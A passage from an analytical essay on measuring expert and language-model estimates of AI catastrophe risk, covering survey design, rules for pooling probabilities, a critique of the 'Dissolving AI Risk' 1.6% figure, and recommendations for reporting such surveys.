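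The correlation also doesn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, since worried people may read more about it. To test the effect of reading directly, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, three of them warnings about technology and one a neutral article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A short text is a weak substitute for years of study, but the XPT superforecasters spent months with the arguments and most of them still gave very low numbers, so unfamiliarity can't explain their scepticism.

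### Predicting what others will predict

The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who were better at predicting one another's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. If skill at predicting other people's views reflects good judgement in general, this would be a reason to give more weight to the lower estimates.

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, and it has some support from questions with known answers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it produced forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. The first assumption is doubtful when there is little evidence to study. The second no longer holds once an earlier tournament's medians are public,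 because participants can copy them.

The link with low risk estimates could also be an artefact. People often assume that others think as they do. If a group's median estimate is 0.4% and two participants both guess that it equals their own, the one who believes 0.5% will score far better than the one who believes 10%, without knowing anything more about AI or other people. In a tournament where most participants gave low numbers, this would make sceptics look like better judges.

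### How independent are the answers?

XPT participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, so at least some individual errors cancelled out. But the errors that both groups shared remained, such as underestimating progress in AI and overestimating progress in green technology.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* respondents are worth only

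*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the most common ESPAI question, a correlation of just 0.1 would reduce their answers to the equivalent of ten independent guesses. With a correlation of 0.01, they would be worth 93. We can't estimate ρ from the survey, because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and leaves no trace in how they are spread.

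The correlation between experts' errors is probably well above zero, because AI researchers read the same papers, follow the same news and may have seen the same survey results. LEAP's written explanations show how a single source can influence many forecasts. Panelists with high forecasts repeatedly cited DeepMind's statement about the Millennium Prize problems, and Mayland called it the biggest factor in his own forecast.

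### When 241 language models agree

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put the most common ESPAI question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each for a probability, a 90% interval and a short explanation. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the 23 points among the researchers. If the answers had come from 241 independent experts, the standard error of their mean would be only 0.3 points.

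Kauk ran every model five times at each available reasoning setting, so we know how reliable the answers were. Reliability was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five. Both figures agree with the usual formula for averaging *k* answers of reliability *R*:

*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*) = (5 × 0.54) / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85

No survey of AI researchers has published a comparable figure for their answers about catastrophe. The models' averaged answers are consistent and agree closely by the standards of survey research, but this adds hardly any new evidence about AI risk, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including the ESPAI results. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the models' shared position is unlikely to be an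 independent judgement.

Some differences between models are harder to attribute to copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may reflect better judgement, but more capable models may also have absorbed more of the writing that warns about AI, or gone through different training afterwards. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, though they agreed more closely with one another.

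Kauk proposes testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If models trained without anyone's p(doom) still answered 10%, they could not be copying the number, but their agreement could still come from training on the same arguments.

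## How should the answers be combined into one figure?

The 1,321 answers to the most common direct question in ESPAI have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Which figure is more useful depends on why the respondents disagree. If they have the same evidence and differ only through random error, we want a rule that cancels out the errors, but if they know different things, we want a rule that adds up what they know, which no kind of average does.

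### Five answers and four rules

Suppose five researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The mean is 13.2%, and the 50% answer contributes 10 of those points. The median is 5%. A *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one answer at each end leaves 1%, 5% and 10%, which average 5.3%.

The *geometric mean of odds* takes three steps. We convert each answer to odds, average the logarithms of the odds, and convert the result back to a probability:

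log O = (log o₁ + log o₂ + … + log oₙ) / n

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The odds in the example are 0, 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 1. Zero has no logarithm, and leaving it in would make the pooled probability 0% whatever the other four people answered, so an analyst has to replace it with a small number. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.7% if the analyst replaces 0% with 0.5%, 3.5% with 0.1%, and 0.9% with one in a million.

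There is no standard replacement for a forecast of 0%. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) changed such forecasts to 0.01%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2022), by the same four researchers using data from the same tournaments, changed them to 1%. In the five-answer example, these replacements would give 2.2% and 5.4%.

### Which rules depend most on the extremes?

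In a second-order model, people who are very unsure may answer 0% or 50% under the mode rule, even though their beliefs average 10%. The table compares this reading with the three readings of zero.

| Reading of the extreme answers | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% means 0.5% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 0% means 0.1% | 13.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 3.5% |
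| 0% means one in a million | 13.2% | 5.3% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0% and 50% both mean 10% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 10% | 5.6% |

The geometric mean of odds is by far the most sensitive to what 0% means, and the mean is the most sensitive, in percentage points, to what 50% means. The median doesn't depend on how far an answer is from the middle, but it does depend on which side the answer is on. It doubles here because the second-order reading moves the 0% from below the middle to above it. The same correction nearly halves another headline figure.

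The 7.2% also takes the answers of 1%, 5% and 10% at face value, but under the modal model they are the peaks of lopsided beliefs with higher averages. If those three people are fairly sure (a precision *n* of 100), the mean of the five beliefs is 7.7%. If they are as unsure as the typical HRS respondent (*n* = 7.2), it is 14.6%, which is higher than the uncorrected mean. The model could therefore justify either raising or lowering the mean, and we can't determine from ESPAI which precision is right.

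In a real survey, the effect of zeros depends on how common they are. If one answer in 20 is zero, treating the zeros as one in a million instead of 0.5% lowers the pooled odds by about a third. In the 2022 ESPAI round, 25% of respondents gave 0% for extremely bad outcomes, so the same change would divide the pooled odds by more than eight.

### What does each rule assume?

The mean is exactly right if one respondent has the correct probability and we have no idea which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell whom to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

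The median suits a group in which some people are wildly wrong, provided that about as many err upwards as downwards. A trimmed mean depends on a similar assumption, but it averages the answers left after the highest and lowest are removed. It works best when the extremes are mostly misunderstandings or typing errors. If the person who said 50% is the only one who has studied the problem, trimming removes the best answer.

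Using the geometric mean of odds means assuming that people are as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold. It is also sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Suppose an outsider says 10%, and a specialist says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1% to 0.3%. This sensitivity is useful if the specialist has evidence for the smaller number, but it is a drawback if people choose between 0.1% and 0.01% more or less at random, as the public's answers in the "1 in X" format suggest many do.

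Another argument for pooling odds is that evidence that changes everyone's odds by the same factor can be applied before or after pooling with the same result. Suppose two people answer 1% and 50%, and then both see evidence that should triple the odds of catastrophe. Their answers become 2.9% and 75%. The geometric mean of the new odds corresponds to 23%, the same as if we had pooled the original answers and then tripled the odds. With the arithmetic mean, the order changes the result. Averaging the new answers gives 39%, while tripling the odds of the old average gives 51%.

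Defenders of the mean reply that evidence should also change how much we trust each person. If the person who said 1% had considered the new evidence quite likely and the other had considered it very unlikely, the first deserves more weight afterwards. The mean also passes the test when the weights are adjusted this way.

All four rules give a figure between the lowest and highest answers. Satopää and colleagues point out that such averages treat disagreement as noise. If people disagree because they have different evidence, averaging discards some of what the group knows.

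### What happened when the outcomes were known?

The best evidence on these rules comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. In their 2022 comparison, Satopää and colleagues applied several rules to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. Averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved their expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but averaging also increased bias and lost information, which together worsened it by 0.02.

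The added bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose careful estimate would be 2% can err upwards by 20 points but downwards by only two. Random errors therefore pull the mean of small probabilities towards 50%, however many people are surveyed. Trimming removed most of this bias among untrained forecasters but made little difference among superforecasters. Because the right amount of trimming can't be known in advance, Satopää and colleagues suggest averaging *probits* instead. A probit is the point on a standard normal curve with the given probability to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 2.5% becomes about −1.96. Averaging probits reduced noise without adding bias.

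Probits behave much like log odds in the middle of the scale, but they stretch tiny probabilities less. In the five-answer example, treating 0% as one in a million gives a probit average of 2.3%, compared with 0.9% for the geometric mean of odds. So when the answers are extreme, evidence for one method doesn't necessarily support the other.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) also supports averaging log odds, using forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. This average, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of the odds, was more accurate than both the mean and the median, and a version pushed further from 50% was more accurate still.

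The forecasting site Metaculus provides a larger set of questions. These are the scores on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions when every forecaster's latest prediction gets equal weight. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 50% by a factor of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

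The first three rules rank in the same order as in the geopolitical tournament, but the differences are small. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean of odds. Which forecasters are included, and how recently they considered the question, can matter more than the formula used to combine their answers.

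In these results, the geometric mean of odds performed modestly better on ordinary questions. They are weak evidence of how it would perform on answers like those in the XPT, where superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 billion. The Metaculus forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, so nobody could lower the pooled odds by entering one in a billion.

### Why extremizing lowers a small probability

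*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds O to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = Oᵃ

A probability of 5% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19. Setting *a* = 2 squares those odds to 1 to 361, which lowers the probability to 0.28%. The same setting raises a probability of 95% to 99.7%.

Extremizing can improve a forecast because people may hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each learns something different that lowers their probability to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Any average of their answers is 20%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds and get 1 to 16, or about 6%. Extremizing with *a* = 2 gives the same result.

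The calculation changes if the forecasters don't start at 50%. Suppose both initially put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2. Together they raise the odds from 1:99 to about 1:3.6, a probability of 22%. Ordinary extremizing would instead lower the pooled answer from 5% to 0.28%.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) states that moving the average forecast towards 0% or 100% improves it only if the event's prior probability is 50%. Otherwise, the forecast should move away from the prior. People disagree about the prior for AI catastrophe at least as much as they disagree about the evidence, so we don't know which way to move the average.

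How far to push the average away from 50% is also uncertain. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that, under its assumptions, a small push is more likely to improve a probit average than to worsen it, but for some sets of forecasts the best adjustment is toward 50%. In the geopolitical data, the best value of *a* was between 1.161 and 3.921, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of the results. Applied to the 4.7% in the five-answer example, the lower value gives 3.0% and the higher one gives about 1 in 130,000.

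Forecasters can choose *a* by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. If events that a group gives a 20% chance happen only 10% of the time, its forecasts of this kind should be more extreme. The right value can change. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so a value that suited the earlier questions would have been too large for the later ones. For AI catastrophe, there is no set of past cases on which to tune *a*.

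Even without outcomes, we can guess that extremizing helps less when people share most of their information. In the 2022 comparison, Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule designed to separate noise from private information, which usually pushes forecasts away from an assumed prior of 50%. It was the most accurate of the statistical rules for untrained people working alone, but it did worse than a plain average of probits for groups made up almost entirely of teammates, who had already discussed the questions. AI researchers who read the same papers are probably more like the teammates than the people working alone.

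### Separating bias, information and noise

Correcting a pooled forecast properly requires knowing why individual forecasts are wrong. The model in *Bias, Information, Noise* groups these reasons into three kinds. Satopää and colleagues explain them with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25%.

A forecaster who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary because of *information*. A forecaster who sees nothing but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is a *bias*. A forecaster who sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first toss will also say 50% or 0%, but these answers are *noise*, because they have no connection with the outcome. The informed forecaster and the noisy one give the same range of answers, so we can tell them apart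 only by comparing their answers with the results of the game.

The model represents all the evidence that determines an event by a normally distributed number Z*, with mean μ* and variance 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster bases their answer on another normally distributed number, Z, for which

mean of Z = μ* + μ

variance of Z = γ + δ

covariance of Z and Z* = γ

forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

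Here μ is bias, γ is information and δ is noise, and Φ converts a point on the normal curve into a probability. The forecaster doesn't know about the bias or noise, so they don't adjust for either.

Satopää and colleagues tested their method on simulated forecasters who resembled the Good Judgment Project's untrained participants, with a bias of 0.5, information of 0.2 and noise of 1. The events happened 21% of the time. With these values, the median forecast would be 37%, compared with 18% without the bias.

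Suppose ESPAI's median of 5% came from a group with the same bias and the same amount of information. Removing the bias would lower the median to 1.4%. If the bias were equally large in the other direction, removing it would raise the median to 14%. ESPAI's data fit both cases equally well.

Choosing between them with this method requires known outcomes. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". Each of their comparisons of real forecasters used between 87 and 191 resolved questions and grouped all the events into one class, changes to the status quo.

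An equivalent analysis for AI catastrophe would need perhaps 100 resolved questions about AI-related harms, answered by the same experts who forecast catastrophe. There could be enough questions if we included smaller accidents, cyberattacks and financial losses. We would then have to assume that someone who overestimates the chance of a damaging cyberattack overestimates the chance of extinction by a similar amount. The XPT gives little support for this assumption. Its participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology, so the direction of their bias could easily differ between a cyberattack and extinction too.

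Asking people the same question twice would reveal only the noise that makes their answers fluctuate. A person can also have a permanent quirk, such as always choosing 10% for anything alarming. If that quirk has no connection with the outcome, it is also noise in this model, but repeating the survey would not reveal it because the answer would stay the same.

### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reached 1.6%

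*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay Alex Bates posted online as Froolow, is a well-known attempt to extract more from survey answers. Bates surveyed 42 people from internet communities with a strong interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probability of six steps towards catastrophe, assuming each time that someone had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the previous steps had happened. The steps came from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

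| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gains the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
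| All six together | 18.7% |

Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, then calculated each of these averages as a geometric mean of odds. Multiplying the averages gives the 18.7%.

Bates then used a different method, taken from a 2018 paper on why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked an answer at random from all the respondents' answers, then multiplied the six numbers. It repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds for all 5,000 products was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate of the risk.

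A single small number among the six usually makes the product small, and no other step can make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. This argument for the low figure applies to a typical product but not to the average one. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and half of the respondents give each step 10% while the other half give it 90%. The possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, which equals the product of the average answers, 50% × 50%. This equality also holds for six steps, as long as the computer picks each answer independently. The mean of Bates's 5,000 products was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

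Which average is right depends on what the 5,000 products represent. The essay treats them as worlds we might live in, some much more dangerous than others. If so, the laws of probability require the mean:

P(catastrophe) = the sum of P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

About 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%. These worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

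The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the estimate. For example, a government might think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and be considering a precaution that is worth taking if the risk is above 15%. The mean is 25%, so the government should take the precaution. If it used the geometric mean of odds, which gives 9%, it would wrongly decide against it.

Alternatively, we could treat the products as the opinions of 5,000 imaginary forecasters. The geometric mean of odds is then a reasonable choice, for the same reasons as with real forecasters. But the products would show only that most of the imaginary forecasters believe the risk is low, not that we probably live in a low-risk world. The essay uses this interpretation for its headline number and the earlier one for its main conclusion.

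Disagreement among respondents is also a flawed measure of the variety of possible worlds. Suppose all 42 respondents thought alignment was equally likely to be trivial or hopeless, and therefore all answered 50%. The method would show no variation, even though every respondent considered two very different worlds possible.

Mixing different people's answers across steps lowers the estimate further, because people who give a high probability for one step tend to give high probabilities for the others, and mixing separates these answers. In the two-step example, if the people who gave 90% for the first step also gave 90% for the second, multiplying each person's own answers would give 81% or 1%, with a mean of 41% instead of 25%. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean was 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Some of the gap may come from missing answers.

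The survey also asked the 42 people directly for the overall probability, and their pooled answer was 23.2%. This is ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each person's probabilities for the steps, although both figures are geometric means of odds. Dividing a question into steps can lower the result artificially, because people avoid probabilities near 100% even for steps they consider almost certain. Six answers of 60% multiply to less than 5%. Asking for a single number can raise the result, because a vivid story makes people forget how many things have to go wrong. These data can't show which figure is closer to the respondents' real beliefs.

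Bates cautions against overemphasizing the 1.6% and considers the spread of estimates more important. One practical recommendation is to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, since the two cases call for different policies. That advice doesn't depend on the disputed average. The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges don't endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

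### Would second-order weights do better?

An analyst with a second-order model could replace each answer with an estimate of the person's average belief, or give more weight to the answers of people who seem surer. The two methods can give different results even when they treat the same people as unsure. If the 0% and the 50% in the five-answer example come from people who are very unsure, replacing both with 10% gives a mean of 7.2%. Giving them no weight leaves 1%, 5% and 10%, with a mean of 5.3%.

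Weighting by certainty has a good statistical basis when certainty reflects accuracy. If people's errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weights are proportional to

1 / (variance of that person's error)

Someone whose typical error is 5 points should then count four times as much as someone whose typical error is 10. But a second-order model estimates how sure people feel, and confident people can be badly wrong. If both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration are confident, for example, these weights give both more influence, including whichever is further from the truth.

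Some evidence supports replacing answers with estimated beliefs, but it comes only from questions about survival, where Hudomiet and Willis's modal model reduced the error for the oldest respondents. Death records showed that their answers should be corrected downwards, whereas for AI catastrophe the same model can move the mean up or down.

Forecasting tournaments could provide a better test. Participants would give a probability for each of several hundred unlikely events that will be settled within a year or two, and say whether they were "just unsure". Researchers would fit the second-order model to half of the events, then compare its pooled forecasts for the other half with the plain mean, median and geometric mean of odds. For 200 unrelated events, a median of 5% would imply that about 10 will happen, while a corrected figure of 10% would imply about 20. That difference is large enough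 that the results would usually favour the better method.

Until a model passes such a test, second-order weights are no improvement on a plain mean or median of catastrophe forecasts. Those simple rules have known weaknesses, but the weighted result depends on a precision that nobody has measured. The median still describes the middle opinion well. For a decision, the mean is the better starting point if we can't tell which respondents to trust, but anyone using it should check how far it falls if answers of 50% actually mean "I don't know".

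## How should the surveys be asked and reported?

A minister who has to decide this week whether to require a safety measure needs an average probability of catastrophe. Someone choosing which research to fund also needs to know how much new evidence could change that probability.

### When does uncertainty about a probability matter?

Suppose a precaution costs 16 units and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100 units. Taking the precaution minimizes expected loss if the probability of catastrophe is above 16%. If we are unsure of the probability, we compare 16% with the average of its possible values, weighted by how plausible we think each one is. This average is all we need from our distribution to make a single choice under expected utility.

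Two people might both say 10%, one with a broad distribution, Beta(1, 9), and the other with a narrow one, Beta(10, 90). Neither would take the precaution on that estimate alone, but before deciding they might see one relevant trial, an event with the same unknown probability of going wrong. A bad result adds 1 to the first parameter of each distribution, and a good result adds 1 to the second.

| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
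|---|---|---|
| Average now | 10% | 10% |
| Average after a good result | 1/11 = 9.1% | 10/101 = 9.9% |
| Average after a bad result | 2/11 = 18.2% | 11/101 = 10.9% |
| 95th percentile now | 28% | 15% |
| Value of seeing the trial first | 0.22 units | 0 |

The first person has a 10% chance of seeing a bad result. If they see one, paying 16 units for the precaution would prevent an expected loss of 18.2, a net gain of 2.2. Seeing the trial is therefore worth 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 units to them. The second person would decline the precaution after either result, so the trial is worth nothing to them.

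The width of the curve also matters to people averse to ambiguity. If the two people act on the highest probability they find reasonable, and take that to be the 95th percentile, only the first buys the precaution now.

There are no such repeated trials for AI catastrophe, so the example only illustrates the principle. The example also assumes that both people report their averages. Under the modal response hypothesis, the first person would instead report 0% and the second about 9%.

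Conditional questions are a more practical way to find out how far evidence would move someone. Suppose two researchers both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and think a particular safety method has an even chance of working by 2030. The first might say 2% if the method works and 18% if it fails, while the second might say 9% and 11%. Learning the result could change the first researcher's decision about the precaution, but not the second's. We can find this out without assuming that either researcher has a distribution over probabilities.

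Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, recommends asking how likely an outcome is under different policies, because policymakers can use the answers in cost-benefit calculations.

### Ranges before single numbers

Many HRS respondents gave a single number for their chance of dementia, then gave a range that did not include it. A survey could therefore ask for the lowest and highest probabilities a person finds reasonable before asking for a single number. This would make people consider both ends before they settle on a number such as 5%. Whether this order gives better numbers is unknown, because the dementia study always asked for the single number first.

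The closest evidence comes from questions about quantities, such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. Zhu and colleagues asked people either for five quantiles (the value with a 5% chance of being too high, and so on) or for the probabilities of five ranges. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. However, some people gave quantiles that were out of order, which suggests they misunderstood the task.

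A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the quantiles would have to describe the respondent's own probability. That is a stranger thing to ask about, and no outcome could show whether a range of 1–30% was too wide. A range also requires two more answers per question, so AI Impacts could ask a random half of respondents for one and check whether this changes their single-number estimates.

### Follow-up questions for 0% and 50%

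When HRS interviewers followed up answers of 50%, about two thirds of people said they were "just unsure". An online form could ask a similar follow-up question. For answers of 0%, it could offer the options "impossible", "too small to write down" and "just unsure". The extra question would take perhaps 15 seconds and go only to people who gave a focal answer.

People who choose "too small to write down" could then compare the risk with known rare events. According to Morris, people often treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The Forecasting Research Institute was testing new ways to ask about tiny probabilities, and suggested asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. It also planned to check forecasters' judgements in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known.

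Seven reference risks, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million in tenfold steps, divide the scale into eight parts. If each question halves the remaining parts, three questions are enough to find the part that contains a respondent's estimate. The first comparison might bias answers towards its reference risk, so surveys should vary that risk at random.

Very small answers raise another problem. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. If A means that the argument is correct, then

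P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe given A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe given not A)

A survey could ask respondents how likely their argument is to be wrong and what the risk would be in that case, though both answers would be rough guesses. Suppose someone's argument implies a risk of one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is wrong, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million. The survey should ask people with high estimates too. Someone whose argument implies a 90% risk, but who sees a 20% chance that it is wrong and would then say 5%, should report 73%.

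### Percentages or "1 in X"

Randomly assigning researchers to answer in percentages or as "1 in X" would show whether their answers fall as far as the public's did. The experiment would need only part of a survey's sample. AI Impacts could set aside 660 respondents and divide them into four groups of 165, so that each format is tested with and without examples.

With 330 people answering in each format, the difference in the share answering 10% or more would have a standard error of about four percentage points. In ESPAI 2023 that share was 47% on the main question. A drop as large as the one in the public's answers would be obvious, but a five-point drop could easily be chance. Everyone else would get the usual question, so the results would remain comparable with earlier years.

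If the formats produce different estimates, the experiment won't show which format is more accurate. Earlier research cited in *The effect of the 1‐in‐X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2024) found that "1 in X" makes risks seem larger. People judged a risk of 1 in 200 to be more likely than the identical risk of 5 in 1,000. A respondent who wants to express "unlikely" might therefore choose a larger X than their belief justifies. Journalists comparing 5% with 10% should also avoid writing one as "1 in 20" and the other as "100 in 1,000".

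### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people again is the only direct way to measure reliability. AI Impacts says it paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each, or about $100,000 in total. At that rate, a second answer from 300 of them would cost $15,000. If the reliability is about 0.6, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.07, small enough to tell whether the answers are mostly stable opinion or mostly noise. A gap of several months would make people less likely to remember their first answers, although some would have changed their minds for good reasons by then.

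The demand on experts' patience may matter more than the expense. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, warns that poorly run surveys could tire experts and put them off future ones, which is a serious risk because there are so few experts. It proposes running some studies with PhD students instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also notes that few experts know both AI development and a particular area of risk, and considers using language models to supply estimates. But a language model's estimates can't show whether a human expert would give the same answer if asked again.

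### Scoring predictions of other people's answers

Survey organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose reciprocal scoring instead. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with strong records into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Participants learn their scores within days. The organisers can pair every long-range question with a prediction of this kind.

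However, the two teams could agree on a number in advance, or both guess an obvious one such as 5%, and score perfectly without thinking about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and try to design rules that make such strategies impractical. These rules make the survey more complicated, since it needs separate teams and limits on communication.

Giving more weight to XPT participants who score well on this measure would greatly lower the combined estimate of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares participants' estimates of extinction from any cause by 2100. Superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' answers gave 0.4%, while those in the bottom fifth gave 7%. For experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But the top fifth may have done well only because their own views were more typical. Karger and colleagues want to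 trust such scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes. Until that is shown, the scores are better used to reward effort than to weight answers about catastrophe.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

A *Delphi study* asks experts the same questions several times, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one that ran from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds.

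For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage, such as to democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers, written comments and summaries, and could revise their own answers.

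| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

This format lets experts express uncertainty about how bad the harm will be, and the second scenario makes the results more useful for policy. But the researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies. The ten kinds of harm also aren't well matched in severity. The researchers suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

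The rounds can clear up misunderstandings, but agreement in the last round isn't independent confirmation, because everyone has read the same comments. Unchanged answers don't show that opinions are reliable either, because the form filled in people's previous answers and doing nothing counted as giving the same answer. Anyone repeating the study should publish the first-round answers alongside the final ones and give a random subset of participants a blank form in each round.

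Testing the questions beforehand takes fewer resources. Six experts thought aloud while completing a draft of the survey, and their comments led the researchers to raise the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion. Catastrophe surveys need similar care in defining the outcomes between mass death and extinction. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo notes that the XPT asked about disasters that kill 10% of humanity and ones that leave about 5,000 survivors, with nothing in between. Grilo suspects that many people who answered the extinction question were thinking of disasters that kill 99% of humanity and leave millions alive.

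### What should the results include?

Surveys should report more than a median and a sampling margin. The mean answer to the main ESPAI question has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way, which covers only chance variation in who answered. Publishing the full distribution would show where answers cluster, and a short table of the shares at exactly 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% would make the clusters obvious. A chart with a logarithmic scale would also distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, though it needs a separate place for zero.

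Analysts can also put bounds on the median to allow for rounding. They replace each answer with its interval, sort all the lower ends and take the middle one, then do the same with the upper ends. If every belief lies inside its interval, the true median must lie between these two numbers. Take five invented respondents:

| Answer | How the person rounds | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Uses only 0%, 50% and 100% | 0–25% |
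| 1% | To the nearest 1 | 0.5–1.5% |
| 5% | To the nearest 5 | 2.5–7.5% |
| 10% | To the nearest 10 | 5–15% |
| 50% | To the nearest 10 | 45–55% |

The median of the lower ends is 2.5% and the median of the upper ends is 15%, so the median belief could be from half to three times the reported 5%. Much of that uncertainty comes from the first respondent's zero. If that person rounded to the nearest 5%, the interval for their zero would be 0–2.5% and the upper bound on the median would fall to 7.5%, which is another reason to ask people what they mean by 0%.

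Surveys should report individual uncertainty and disagreement separately, for example as the typical width of respondents' own ranges and the interquartile range of their single best estimates. On one panel, everyone might answer 10% and consider anything from 2% to 30% reasonable. On another, half might firmly answer 2% and the other half firmly answer 30%. Reporting "2–30%" for both would hide the difference. The first panel needs more evidence, while the second needs to find out why its members disagree.

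Surveys should report the results for each version of a question side by side, with the exact wording. AI Impacts does this. It also says that its phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes, so calling the result an extinction risk can mislead. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would fix this, though respondents would have to give one more answer.

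### Rewriting the 5% headline

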